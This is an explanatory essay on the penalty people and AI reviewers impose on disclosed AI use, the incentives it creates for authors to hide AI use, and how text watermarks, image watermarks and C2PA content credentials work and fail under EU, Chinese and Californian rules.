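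Other experiments found no clear differences between groups. Reif and colleagues varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and the penalty stayed about the same. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, largely regardless of the doctors' demographics. Part of that gap may be a reward for avoiding AI. Stereotypes about who is good at programming might explain why the engineers' results differ, but this is a guess.

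In *Penalizing Transparency* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people read the same human-written health article. A photo and short biography presented its author as Asian, Black or White, and as a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Some readers also saw the line "This article was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools". This line lowered their ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

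The penalty didn't differ significantly by the author's race or gender, but this was a weak test. The overall penalty was only moderately significant (p = 0.021), and the difference between two racial groups' penalties is a noisier estimate, because each group's penalty is based on only a third of the readers. If one racial group's penalty had exceeded another's by as much as the average penalty, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it.

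Cheong and colleagues also had two AI raters judge the article, 1,260 times each. The disclosure line lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.112 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.133. Without the line, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.137 points higher under a Black author than under an Asian one, and Qwen rated it 0.133 points higher under a woman than under a man. These preferences mostly disappeared with the line, so the authors the models had favoured lost the most by disclosing. Both models are small and now old, and the test used only one article, so current AI raters may behave differently.

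### Papers that disclose AI use

The ratings of that health article had no consequences. Research papers are a harder case, because AI models now help review them and authors often have to state how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, by Leysen and colleagues at the University of Antwerp, tests how such a statement affects a paper's rating. The researchers took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, where a section on AI use is compulsory, and replaced only the text of that section.

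Each paper appeared with up to nine versions of a statement about AI use. In the baseline version, the authors had used no AI. Other versions disclosed help with grammar and polishing, with code, or with the research, such as feedback on methods and interpretation of results. In the "agent" version, AI had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, while the authors reviewed each step. Three variants named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the agent. In the most extreme version, AI had produced the entire paper, including the ideas.

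Six AI reviewers then filled in a conference review form. Five were language models that gave a rating either immediately or after writing a review. The sixth was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The form has six ratings, from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two. Each reviewer twice judged every version it received, for a total of 23,652 reviews.

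The table shows how far the average rating moved from the no-AI baseline when the models gave a rating without writing a review. For Jev, the table uses the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability. An asterisk marks a change significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Reviewer | Writing help | Research agent | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | -0.01 | -0.11* | -2.42* |
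| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | -0.13 | -0.45* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | -0.05 | -0.19* | -0.37* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | -0.14 | -4.12* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -0.03 | -0.09 | -0.42* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | -0.06 | -0.48* | -0.52* |

Disclosing help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings, and none of the 95% intervals includes a penalty larger than 0.21 points, about 2% of the scale. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings from Jev, Sonnet and Argon, and every reviewer penalised the AI author.

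The penalty was often smaller when the model wrote a review first. Argon's penalty for the agent statement fell from 0.48 to 0.32, and Flash's penalty for the AI author fell from 4.12 to 0.51. But Pro penalised the AI author about equally with or without a review. Perhaps describing a paper's strengths and weaknesses makes some models rely more on the paper and less on the statement.

The researchers can't tell which words caused the penalties. Only the AI-author version disclosed AI use without a statement that the authors took responsibility for the content, so some of its penalty may be because no one was accountable. The agent version was also blunter than most real statements, which tend to describe AI as having "assisted". The test used one wording for each level of AI use, ran the models at low reasoning effort and included no OpenAI model.

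### How a small drop becomes a rejection

To find out how an average loss of 0.19 points out of 10 affects decisions, the researchers simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer rates all 150 papers. It accepts the 41 papers it rates highest, which matches ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%.

Every paper starts with the no-AI statement. The researchers then switch one accepted paper to the agent statement and leave the others unchanged. That paper loses its place if its new rating puts it below the best rejected paper, with ties settled at random. The researchers repeat this for each accepted paper.

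Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review even if the statement stayed the same, because AI reviewers don't always give the same paper the same rating. The researchers therefore also re-judged each accepted paper using a second review of its no-AI version, and subtracted the share rejected this way. The effect of the statement that remained ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points among the reviewers with a significant penalty.

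| Reviewer and setting | Average loss of points | Extra rejections among accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, rating alone | 0.19 | 18 points |
| Sonnet, after a review | 0.13 | 10 points (not significant after correction) |
| Argon, rating alone | 0.48 | 16 points |
| Argon, after a review | 0.32 | 8 points |
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 points |
| Jev, expected rating | 0.44 | 77 points |

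A small average loss can change which papers are rejected because the loss is unevenly spread. The average was 0.19 points, but ratings move in steps of two, so no single review can lower a paper's rating by that amount. When Sonnet gave only a rating, the agent statement lowered the ratings of 20 of the 150 papers, raised 2 and left 128 unchanged. The 20 papers lost about 1.5 points each, averaged over two reviews. With only six possible ratings, many papers share each one, and a paper that drops a step can land among those the conference rejects.

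The last row of the table uses a finer score. Suppose that Jev gives a paper a 75% chance of deserving a 10 and a 25% chance of deserving an 8. The most likely rating is 10, and the expected rating, the average weighted by the probabilities, is

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5.

Suppose the agent statement shifts the probabilities to 53% and 47%. The most likely rating is still 10, so nothing changes for the author if papers are scored that way. But the expected rating falls to 9.06, and if papers are scored by that instead, this one drops below every rival that scored between 9.06 and 9.5.

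In the simulation, the agent statement lowered the expected rating of 144 of the 150 papers. The expected rating took 111 different values, and many accepted papers were only just above the cut-off, so Jev's average loss of 0.44 points pushed most of them below it. Argon's average loss was slightly larger, at 0.48, but raised rejections by only 16 points. The 77-point rise with Jev therefore doesn't mean that Jev is more prejudiced than Argon. The same Jev reviews give a rise of 13 or 77 points, depending on which number the conference uses.

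Real decisions depend on several reviewers and a senior researcher who weighs their views, which should reduce the effect of any one model's penalty. The penalty also matters less if many papers receive it, and if every paper lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. But the AI reviewers lowered some papers' scores much more than others, and only 24 of the 160 real statements that the researchers read reported agent-like use, so an author who discloses it still stands out.

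### The incentive to hide

The penalty for disclosure therefore depends on how the author used AI. Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of acceptance, disclosing an AI agent cuts this to 64%, and the conference rejects any paper it catches hiding AI use. Hiding the agent then gives better odds if the chance of getting caught is below 16/80, or 20%. Disclosing help with grammar doesn't seem to lower the chance of acceptance, so even a small chance of getting caught makes disclosure the better choice.

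*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found that 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions carried a disclosure statement, and that the tasks disclosed most often were polishing text and editing code. The 109 computer scientists who answered its survey thought disclosure more necessary when AI proposes hypotheses, helps to develop theories or generates synthetic data. This is weak evidence that researchers hide those uses, because they may simply use AI more for polishing and code. Of the ICLR statements, 77% did not include a declaration that the authors took responsibility for the work.

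Making the disclosure section compulsory, as ICLR did for 2027, removes the option of saying nothing. None of the 160 statements the Antwerp researchers read reported using no AI. But some were vague, and a phrase like "assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting commas or drafting the whole text. An author can still hide the use of an agent by writing a sentence that is accurate but uninformative.

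Disclosure is much rarer in journals. He and Bu estimated that 40 papers had signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. They got this ratio by dividing their estimate of the share of AI content in early 2025 by the share of papers with a disclosure, which was 0.43%. A ratio of 40 therefore implies an AI share of about 17%. Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with an AI policy, about the same as the share of journals that had one, so having a policy doesn't seem to have made disclosure much more common.

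The ratio doesn't measure how many authors were dishonest. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form. Their method also can't distinguish polishing from generating text, and many authors may think polishing is too minor to mention. Disclosure was also growing quickly, from 0.01% of papers in early 2023.

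Most authors who use AI don't disclose it even when asked. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports that journals of the American Association for Cancer Research found AI-generated text in 36% of submitted abstracts, but only 9% of authors disclosed AI use when asked. If the detector was right and that 9% all submitted flagged abstracts, three quarters of the authors who used AI for their abstracts didn't disclose it.

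Some nondisclosure is deliberate. In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to mention the tool. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) point out in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* that authors also forget what the AI wrote. They cite an experiment in which people used AI for part of a creative task and, a week later, often misremembered whether they or the AI had written a sentence.

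Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form where authors enter what they used AI for, and it turns their answers into a disclosure statement. In a test with 31 academics, the form produced longer and more complete statements without making the academics less comfortable with disclosing. The form should help authors who forget or don't know what to write. It won't help those who expect a penalty, and more complete statements could increase the penalty by revealing uses that a vague statement would have left out.

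### Requiring the statement but withholding it from the rater

A conference can encourage honesty by making it riskier to hide AI use or by reducing the penalty for disclosing it. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* favours enforcement, because an unenforced rule penalises only those who comply. But enforcement needs reliable ways to detect AI use, and a false accusation could harm an honest author more than a small drop in ratings would.

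*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* proposes an easier option: require the disclosure statement but consider hiding it from AI reviewers. The reasoning is similar to that for hiding authors' names. Reviewers should judge a paper by its evidence, whether a master's student collected the data or an AI agent ran the experiments. Hiding the statement keeps it from lowering the rating, and the editors still have a record in case something goes wrong.

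The main objection is that the statement can be useful evidence to a reviewer who can't inspect the code, since an agent may have made mistakes that the paper's authors missed. But the AI reviewers in the experiment lowered their ratings without checking anything. The conference could instead wait until reviewers have given their ratings, then pass the statement to whoever checks the code and data. Papers that disclosed using an agent would then be inspected more closely and would lose points only for faults found in the inspection.

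Software can easily delete the disclosure section before an AI reviewer sees the paper, but the paper may mention AI elsewhere, and in the experiment the AI reviewers noticed the mismatch in a few papers. Human reviewers may also recognise AI's style. The Antwerp researchers cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that detectable AI text lowered human reviewers' ratings of weak papers but not of strong ones. The Antwerp researchers know of no study on whether the disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, so the case for withholding it from people is weaker.

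Authors also have to believe that reviewers won't see the statement, or they will keep writing vague ones. Even if reviewers don't see it, the statement would normally appear with the published paper, and colleagues and hiring committees who read it may think less of the author. Disclosure may still be worthwhile for the author, since the paper has been accepted by then.

The 23,652 reviews cost about $1,380, so a conference could cheaply check whether its own AI reviewer changes its decisions when the statement changes. To find out whether hiding statements from reviewers makes authors more honest, it could promise a random half of them that reviewers won't see their statements, then compare how many in each half report using an agent. If the numbers were the same, fear of the reviewers would probably not be the main reason for vague statements.

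## What watermarks and content credentials can and cannot show

A machine-readable mark depends less on the author's honesty than a disclosure statement does, because the AI system adds the mark while producing the content. Watermarks are part of the content, while content credentials are signed records attached to a file. Either can show that a particular company's AI probably handled something, though the lack of a mark proves very little. These marks can't show that the content is true or whose ideas it contains.

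### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. A watermark uses these choices to leave a pattern. In the textbook scheme, which researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then makes the favoured ones somewhat more likely. The split changes at every step, so no word is favoured throughout the text and readers don't see a pattern.

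A detector with the key repeats the split at each token and counts the favoured ones. Text written without the key contains them only by chance. If the text has T tokens, g of them favoured, and the favoured share of the vocabulary is γ, then

z = (g - γT) / √(Tγ(1 - γ)).

The top line is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number when only chance is at work. For a text of 200 tokens with 130 favoured ones, and half the vocabulary favoured,

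z = (130 - 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

Text written without the key would score that high about once in 70,000 times.

The same share of favoured tokens is stronger evidence of a watermark in a longer passage. If 65% of the tokens are again favoured in a 50-token passage, z is 2.1, which chance alone would reach about one time in 60. With 800 tokens, z is 8.5.

### The method that providers use in 2026

The textbook scheme changes the odds of the model's words, which could make the writing slightly worse. Claude's watermark avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. A model normally uses a random number to settle a close choice between words. With the watermark, the secret key and the last few words settle it instead. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. This family of methods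 goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

SynthID-Text does this with a kind of knockout tournament. The model draws candidate words with its usual probabilities, the key gives each possible word a score of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey", and the tournament has two candidates. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time. The key is equally likely to produce any of the four possible combinations of scores for the two words.

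| Scores from the key | Chance that "overcast" wins | Chance that the winning word has a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "overcast" 1, "grey" 0 | 75% | 75% |
| "overcast" 0, "grey" 1 | 25% | 75% |
| Both 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Both 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 62.5% |

On average, "overcast" still wins half the time, so the model's word probabilities don't change. But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Over 200 such choices, the expected number of words with a score of 1 is 125, compared with 100 in unmarked text. That gives a z-score of about 3.5 from a single round, and the published method runs many rounds with new scores.

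The table also shows that the watermark has no effect when the model is certain of the next word, because both candidates are the same and the key makes no difference. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow. In a factual passage of 200 tokens with only 40 even choices, one round would produce about 105 tokens with a score of 1, and z would be 0.7, indistinguishable from chance. Computer code has the same problem, because most of it has to be exact.

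According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. She was replying to critics who argued, when Anthropic announced its watermark, that it must make Claude's writing worse. Google DeepMind also tested this by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't differ significantly from other users' ratings, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. A watermark should therefore change a rating only if someone runs a detector and shows the rater the result.

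### Watermarks in images

An image watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes, spread across the whole picture, that only the matching detector can recover. A photograph has millions of pixels, so it has much more room for a pattern than a paragraph does. Developers design these marks to survive ordinary handling such as cropping, compression and screenshots, though heavy changes can still destroy them. They can add the mark to a finished picture or build it into the model that generates the picture.

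OpenAI has a public page where people can upload a picture to check whether its tools made it. According to techyes (2026), the page checks for a SynthID watermark and content credentials. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

### What content credentials record

Content credentials follow an open standard, C2PA, that Adobe, Google, Microsoft and other companies support. They attach a record to a file that can show which camera or program made it, when, and what edits followed. The program that writes the record also includes a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents change. It then signs the record with a private key, and a certificate links that key to a company.

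Software called a validator checks whether the signature matches the note, whether the certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list, and whether the file still matches its fingerprint. The result is valid if all three checks succeed, and invalid if someone has changed the note or the protected part of the file. It is incomplete if the note is intact but part of the history is missing, for example because someone edited the picture in software that keeps no record before another program signed it. Many files have no note, which is different from having an invalid one.

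A valid result shows that a picture's record is intact, but the picture can still mislead. A real photograph of a flood, for example, can carry a perfect record and a caption that names the wrong country. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labeling AI pictures made people more likely to believe posts of this kind.

### Weaknesses in the standard

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA doesn't reliably achieve even its narrower aims. The standard's only security claims are that validators can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file. The researchers analysed the specifications, tested widely used validators and found several ways these claims fail.

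- **Cancelled certificates still work.** The photographer Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the cancellation. The standard makes checking for cancelled certificates optional, partly to protect privacy.
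- **Dates can change.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so a forger can replace it without breaking the signature.
- **Some parts of the file have no protection.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a picture's location in an unprotected part of the file. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
- **Records expire.** A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

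The cryptography is sound, and the problems come from how the C2PA standard uses it. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

Most of these attacks help someone pass off a fake as a genuine photograph, or make a genuine photograph look as if it was taken elsewhere or on another day. They matter less for marking AI output, because a person who wants to hide the AI's involvement can just delete the record. But EU law relies on this technology for marking AI output. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that C2PA is the only technology that meets the EU code's requirements for signed metadata (information stored in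 a file alongside its content).

### Errors that mislead raters

Several kinds of error can mislead a teacher, editor or reviewer interpreting a detector's result.

The detector may miss a mark. In the textbook scheme, if watermarked text averages 65% favoured tokens and the detector flags text only at a z-score of 4.2 or more, it catches about half of 200-token texts but only about 2% of 50-token ones. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation in another program can remove the mark. Some AI-generated text never had one, because it came from an older model or from a provider that doesn't mark text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older Claude models may not reliably leave a watermark when a developer changes certain randomness settings.

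A file can also lose its content credentials by accident, for example when someone takes a screenshot, converts a picture to another format or saves it again. The EU's code calls for providers to use both a watermark and signed metadata for pictures, audio and video, so that one can survive if the other is lost.

It is risky to treat unmarked content as human, because some AI content has no mark. Suppose AI made 400 of 1,000 posts on a platform and 61% of those 400 have a label, which is the rate in the audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that LeeYouk cites. The unlabelled posts are then 156 made by AI and 600 made by people. AI made two in five of all the posts but only about one in five of the unlabelled ones, so a missing label is weak evidence that a person made the post.

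False alarms are rare if the threshold is strict, but a lenient threshold can do a lot of harm. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written text in 100, a publisher that checks 10,000 human-written manuscripts will suspect 100 innocent authors. Using many detectors makes this worse. Each provider has its own key, so a thorough checker has to query each provider's detector. With 20 independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the chance that at least one flags a given human text is

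1 - 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires low error rates but sets no maximum. Until there are accepted benchmarks, companies that sign the code test their detectors against their own benchmarks.

The most common mistake may be to misread a correct result. A watermark shows that a model chose many of the words, but the ideas are often entirely a person's own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could end up with an AI mark on the text. Anthropic replied two days later, in effect, that this depends on the task. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's and the mark may be too faint to detect, but a translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

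Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it gets the same mark as someone who asks Claude to make up the whole paper. Content credentials have a similar limit. Anthropic's public tool for reading them, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, can report only that Claude may have made or processed a file, not who authored its contents. The standard allows more detailed records, and the Code encourages providers to list the type of edit, such as removing an object. The Code also allows detectors to report what proportion of the content the AI produced, but doesn't require this.

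Someone may also remove a mark on purpose, or add one to human work to discredit its author. No current method rules out either. The Code requires companies to test how well their marks resist copying, removal and tampering, and forbids them to offer tools for getting around marks. A detector's result is therefore a good reason to ask an author questions before deciding whether to reject the work.

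### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark the systems' output. It requires deployers, the organisations and professionals that use those systems, to label deepfakes and some texts. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that a provider's mark doesn't fulfil the deployer's duty to label. The Act doesn't treat someone who uses AI in a purely personal capacity as a deployer. A man who shares a deepfake of a politician with his friends for fun therefore doesn't have to label it, and the only sign of its origin may be a mark that his friends can't see.

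| | Who adds it | Who can read it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Provider | Whoever has access to the provider's detector, often only approved organisations | The provider's model probably chose many of the words |
| Image watermark | Provider | Anyone, through the provider's detector, if the public may see the image | The provider's model probably made or altered the picture |
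| Content credentials | Provider, camera or editing software | Anyone with a C2PA validator | What the signer recorded about the file's origin and edits |
| Visible AI label | Deployer | Every reader or viewer | The deployer disclosed the use of AI |

The marking duty now covers older systems too, because their grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Nobody has to label content they published before August.

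According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines exempt source code, single words, image captions and messages between machines from marking, as well as tools that only help with standard editing, such as spell-checkers. But providers may mark more than the law requires. Anthropic watermarks all text that its supported models generate, so a detected mark doesn't mean that the text legally counts as AI-generated.

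The duty to label text is narrower still. It covers subjects open to public debate, such as politics, health and the environment, but not fiction, product descriptions or a chatbot's reply that only one user sees. Human-reviewed text with a responsible editor is also exempt, but according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the reviewer must be competent in the subject and do more than a quick sign-off or spell-check, and any substantive change by AI after the review cancels the exemption.

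Given this exemption, when a news site labels an article because the law requires it, readers can infer that nobody adequately reviewed the text or that nobody took responsibility for it. That is a much better reason to doubt the article than the use of AI. But a newspaper that reviews its articles and labels them anyway, to be open about using AI, would display the same icon, so readers couldn't tell the difference.

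The rules for deepfakes don't have that exemption. Paul, Weiss explain that a picture whose subject could plausibly be real can count as a deepfake even if it isn't photorealistic and its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. For films, satire and other creative works, the law requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, such as a line in the credits.

### The Code and its icons

Article 50 binds companies whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. Signing mainly makes it easier to prove compliance, since companies that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods are good enough. The European Commission (2026) list of signatories had 266 names by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek.

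Under the Code, most files need both a watermark and signed metadata. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, doesn't need one, because current methods can't mark it reliably. Most social media posts and product reviews are shorter than that, as are many comments of the kind people rated in *Label Over Logic?*.

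The Code's free icons put the word "generated" or "modified" next to the letters "AI", and a basic version has the letters alone. In user tests across several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word. Deployers can design their own label, but people must be able to recognise it without clicking or hovering. Deployers therefore cannot rely on hover-over disclosures, which fewer than half of Trusting News' participants noticed. Under the Code, the label is meant to inform people that content is artificial, not to rate how trustworthy it is.

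The Code encourages signatories to work with platforms to keep these labels attached as content spreads, and encourages platforms that sign it to keep the metadata, but it does not require either. How many people see a label therefore depends largely on companies that neither made the content nor published it first.

### Rules in China and California

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a mark in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for these metadata marks and warn users when they find them.

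California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and audio, but not text. After a 2025 amendment, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules, to providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers have to mark their output, let users add a visible label and offer a free detection tool. Large platforms were due to follow in 2027, when they would have to show users the provenance data that files carry.

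A company that sells one product everywhere may find it easiest to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. A student in Brazil gets watermarked text because of a European law.

### Who can read the mark

Anyone can check a picture for Claude's content credentials, but most people can't check a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic opens its text detector to regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some companies that have to check their own output. The Code allows this restriction because detectors for plain text can give misleading results, and it requires companies to lift the restriction when better methods become standard.

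The restriction protects people from amateur accusations, since an angry customer or a rival can't run someone's letter through the detector. But an author who had Claude translate a report usually can't find out whether the text carries a detectable mark, while the author's university perhaps can. Someone accused because of a detector's result may not be able to repeat the test. The Code requires detectors to provide a signed copy of a result on request, so an accused author could at least confirm which text was tested and when. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, so it can't show who asked Claude for the text.

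Many institutions that lack access to watermark detectors, or that want to catch text from every model, will probably keep using commercial AI detectors. These have no watermark key, so they look for habits of style, such as favourite phrases, and can flag text by a person who writes that way. A rater who is told that "a detector found AI" should ask which kind of detector it was, because a strong watermark result is much better evidence than a guess based on style.

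By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, which should make checking easier. They can adopt a common way of sending queries to the right detector, put a public signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use, or share a detector among several companies. A signpost would also reduce false alarms, because a checker could query one detector instead of 20. It would help platforms, journals and AI raters look up the origin of everything they receive, including work whose authors disclosed nothing.

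## Would provenance rules reduce the bias or make it worse?

Provenance rules will probably shift the penalty for AI work from some people to others more than they reduce it. People already rate work lower when they suspect AI made it, and they often suspect human work. Provenance marks that worked well would shift some of that suspicion from human work to AI work, but faulty ones would mostly burden honest people, including those whose genuine files fail a check.

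### Suspicion without marks

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that academics write for. Some saw the original press photograph, with or without the agency's credit. Others saw a close imitation made with DALL·E, with or without a caption stating that AI had generated it. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards answered a yes-or-no question about whether the picture was AI-generated.

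| Picture | Thought AI made it | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the picture nor the caption significantly affected newsletter requests. But Adena and colleagues estimate that believing AI made the picture reduces both newsletter demand and the perceived quality of the outlet by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph is real.

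These two results are compatible because the label changed what few people believed, raising the share who thought the AI picture was AI-made by 5.8 points. If each of those additional people became 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, average demand would fall by about 0.6 points. The experiment could have missed a drop that small, because it could rule out only effects larger than about 5.5 points.

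Suspicion might not explain the whole gap, since people who disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture fake. Adena and colleagues tested this using the random assignment of labels. People did rate the outlet lower when the label led them to think the picture was AI-made, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether demand changed. The question also had no "unsure" option, so the 47.2% includes people who were guessing.

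The paper also describes AI pictures as raising demand by about 10 points when nobody notices they are AI-made. This is the same gap in another form, because among people who got the picture's origin wrong, those who saw the AI picture thought it was real and those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. Among people with the same belief, which picture they had seen made no systematic difference.

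Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, found a similar pattern with stock photographs in August 2026. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026) describes the study, in which 77 American adults looked at six versions of a fictional consulting firm's homepage for ten seconds each. Three versions had a stock photograph and three had a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0. Ratings of trust and professionalism did not differ significantly between the two kinds of image, but participants who guessed that a picture was AI-made rated the whole site worse, whether or not they were right. The firm didn't report how many participants suspected AI or test whether their lower ratings were statistically significant, so the study only weakly supports Adena and colleagues.

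People are also bad at telling which images are AI-generated. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI, that American adults identified pictures from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 the figure is 54%, which is close to chance. If people suspect images almost at random, their suspicion harms photographers nearly as much as people who use AI.

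Having to guess who wrote a text may also change what readers pay attention to. In the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who knew whether an abstract was human-written, AI-edited or AI-written gave all three versions higher average ratings for trust, clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness than readers who had to guess, though many of the differences were small. When readers then chose between three versions of the same abstract, 55% of those who knew the authorship picked the AI-edited one, while those who had to guess had no significant preference.

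Akpinar and colleagues describe the guessing readers as "authenticity detectives", who looked for telltale phrases, and the informed readers as "quality assessors", who looked for evidence. The guessing readers made mistakes that hurt human authors. One reader first thought a human-written abstract was by a non-native English speaker, then suspected AI.

The survey is a good argument for telling readers who made a work, but a weaker one for marking rules. One group was told to guess, which most readers of abstracts don't do. The other group learned the truth about every abstract, including the human ones. Under a marking system, readers learn only about the marked items and have to guess about the rest.

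### Who gains and who loses

Suppose AI makes 40% of the items in a feed, and a reader who is sure an item is AI-made rates it 10 points lower on a 100-point scale. A reader who is only partly sure lowers the rating proportionally. Without marks, the reader can't tell the items apart, so each one loses 10 × 0.40 = 4.0 points.

Now suppose that the platform shows marks on 60% of the AI items and, by mistake, on 1% of the human ones. Of 1,000 items, 240 AI items and 6 human items carry a mark, while 160 AI items and 594 human items don't. The chance that AI made an item is then

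marked: 240 / (240 + 6) = 98%

unmarked: 160 / (160 + 594) = 21%.

A marked item loses 9.8 points and an unmarked one loses 2.1. The average loss across all items is still 4.0, because the marks only divide the same 400 AI items into two groups. The average loss for human items falls from 4.0 to 2.2. The 160 unmarked AI items gain about as much, which is the kind of unearned credit that the implied authenticity effect describes. The six human items wrongly marked as AI lose 9.8 points each, more than twice what they lost before.

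The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage. The last column comes from the unrounded figures.

| Share of AI items marked | Loss if marked | Loss if unmarked | Gain from avoiding the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 9.8 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 0.6 | 9.2 |

When more people comply with a marking rule, each remaining evader gains more, because readers have more reason to trust unmarked items. The rule therefore needs more enforcement as it succeeds, which is difficult because those who still evade it are probably the most determined.

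The chance of exposure matters too. In the earlier example of an author deciding whether to hide AI use, disclosure is the better choice once that chance passes 40%. In the audit that LeeYouk cites, platforms labelled 61% of test uploads with standard marks, but only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in areas of serious risk. These figures suggest that disclosure would be the better choice for someone posting an ordinary AI picture, but not for someone posting a deepfake.

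The average loss stays at 4.0 points only if readers start with an accurate idea of how much work is made by AI. If they rarely think about AI and act as if it made 15% of items, each item loses 1.5 points. Marks that alert them to the marked items but leave their view of the others unchanged then make the penalty worse, raising the average loss to about 3.5. If readers start by suspecting that AI made 60% of items, each item loses 6.0 points, and marks that corrected their beliefs would lower the average to 4.0.

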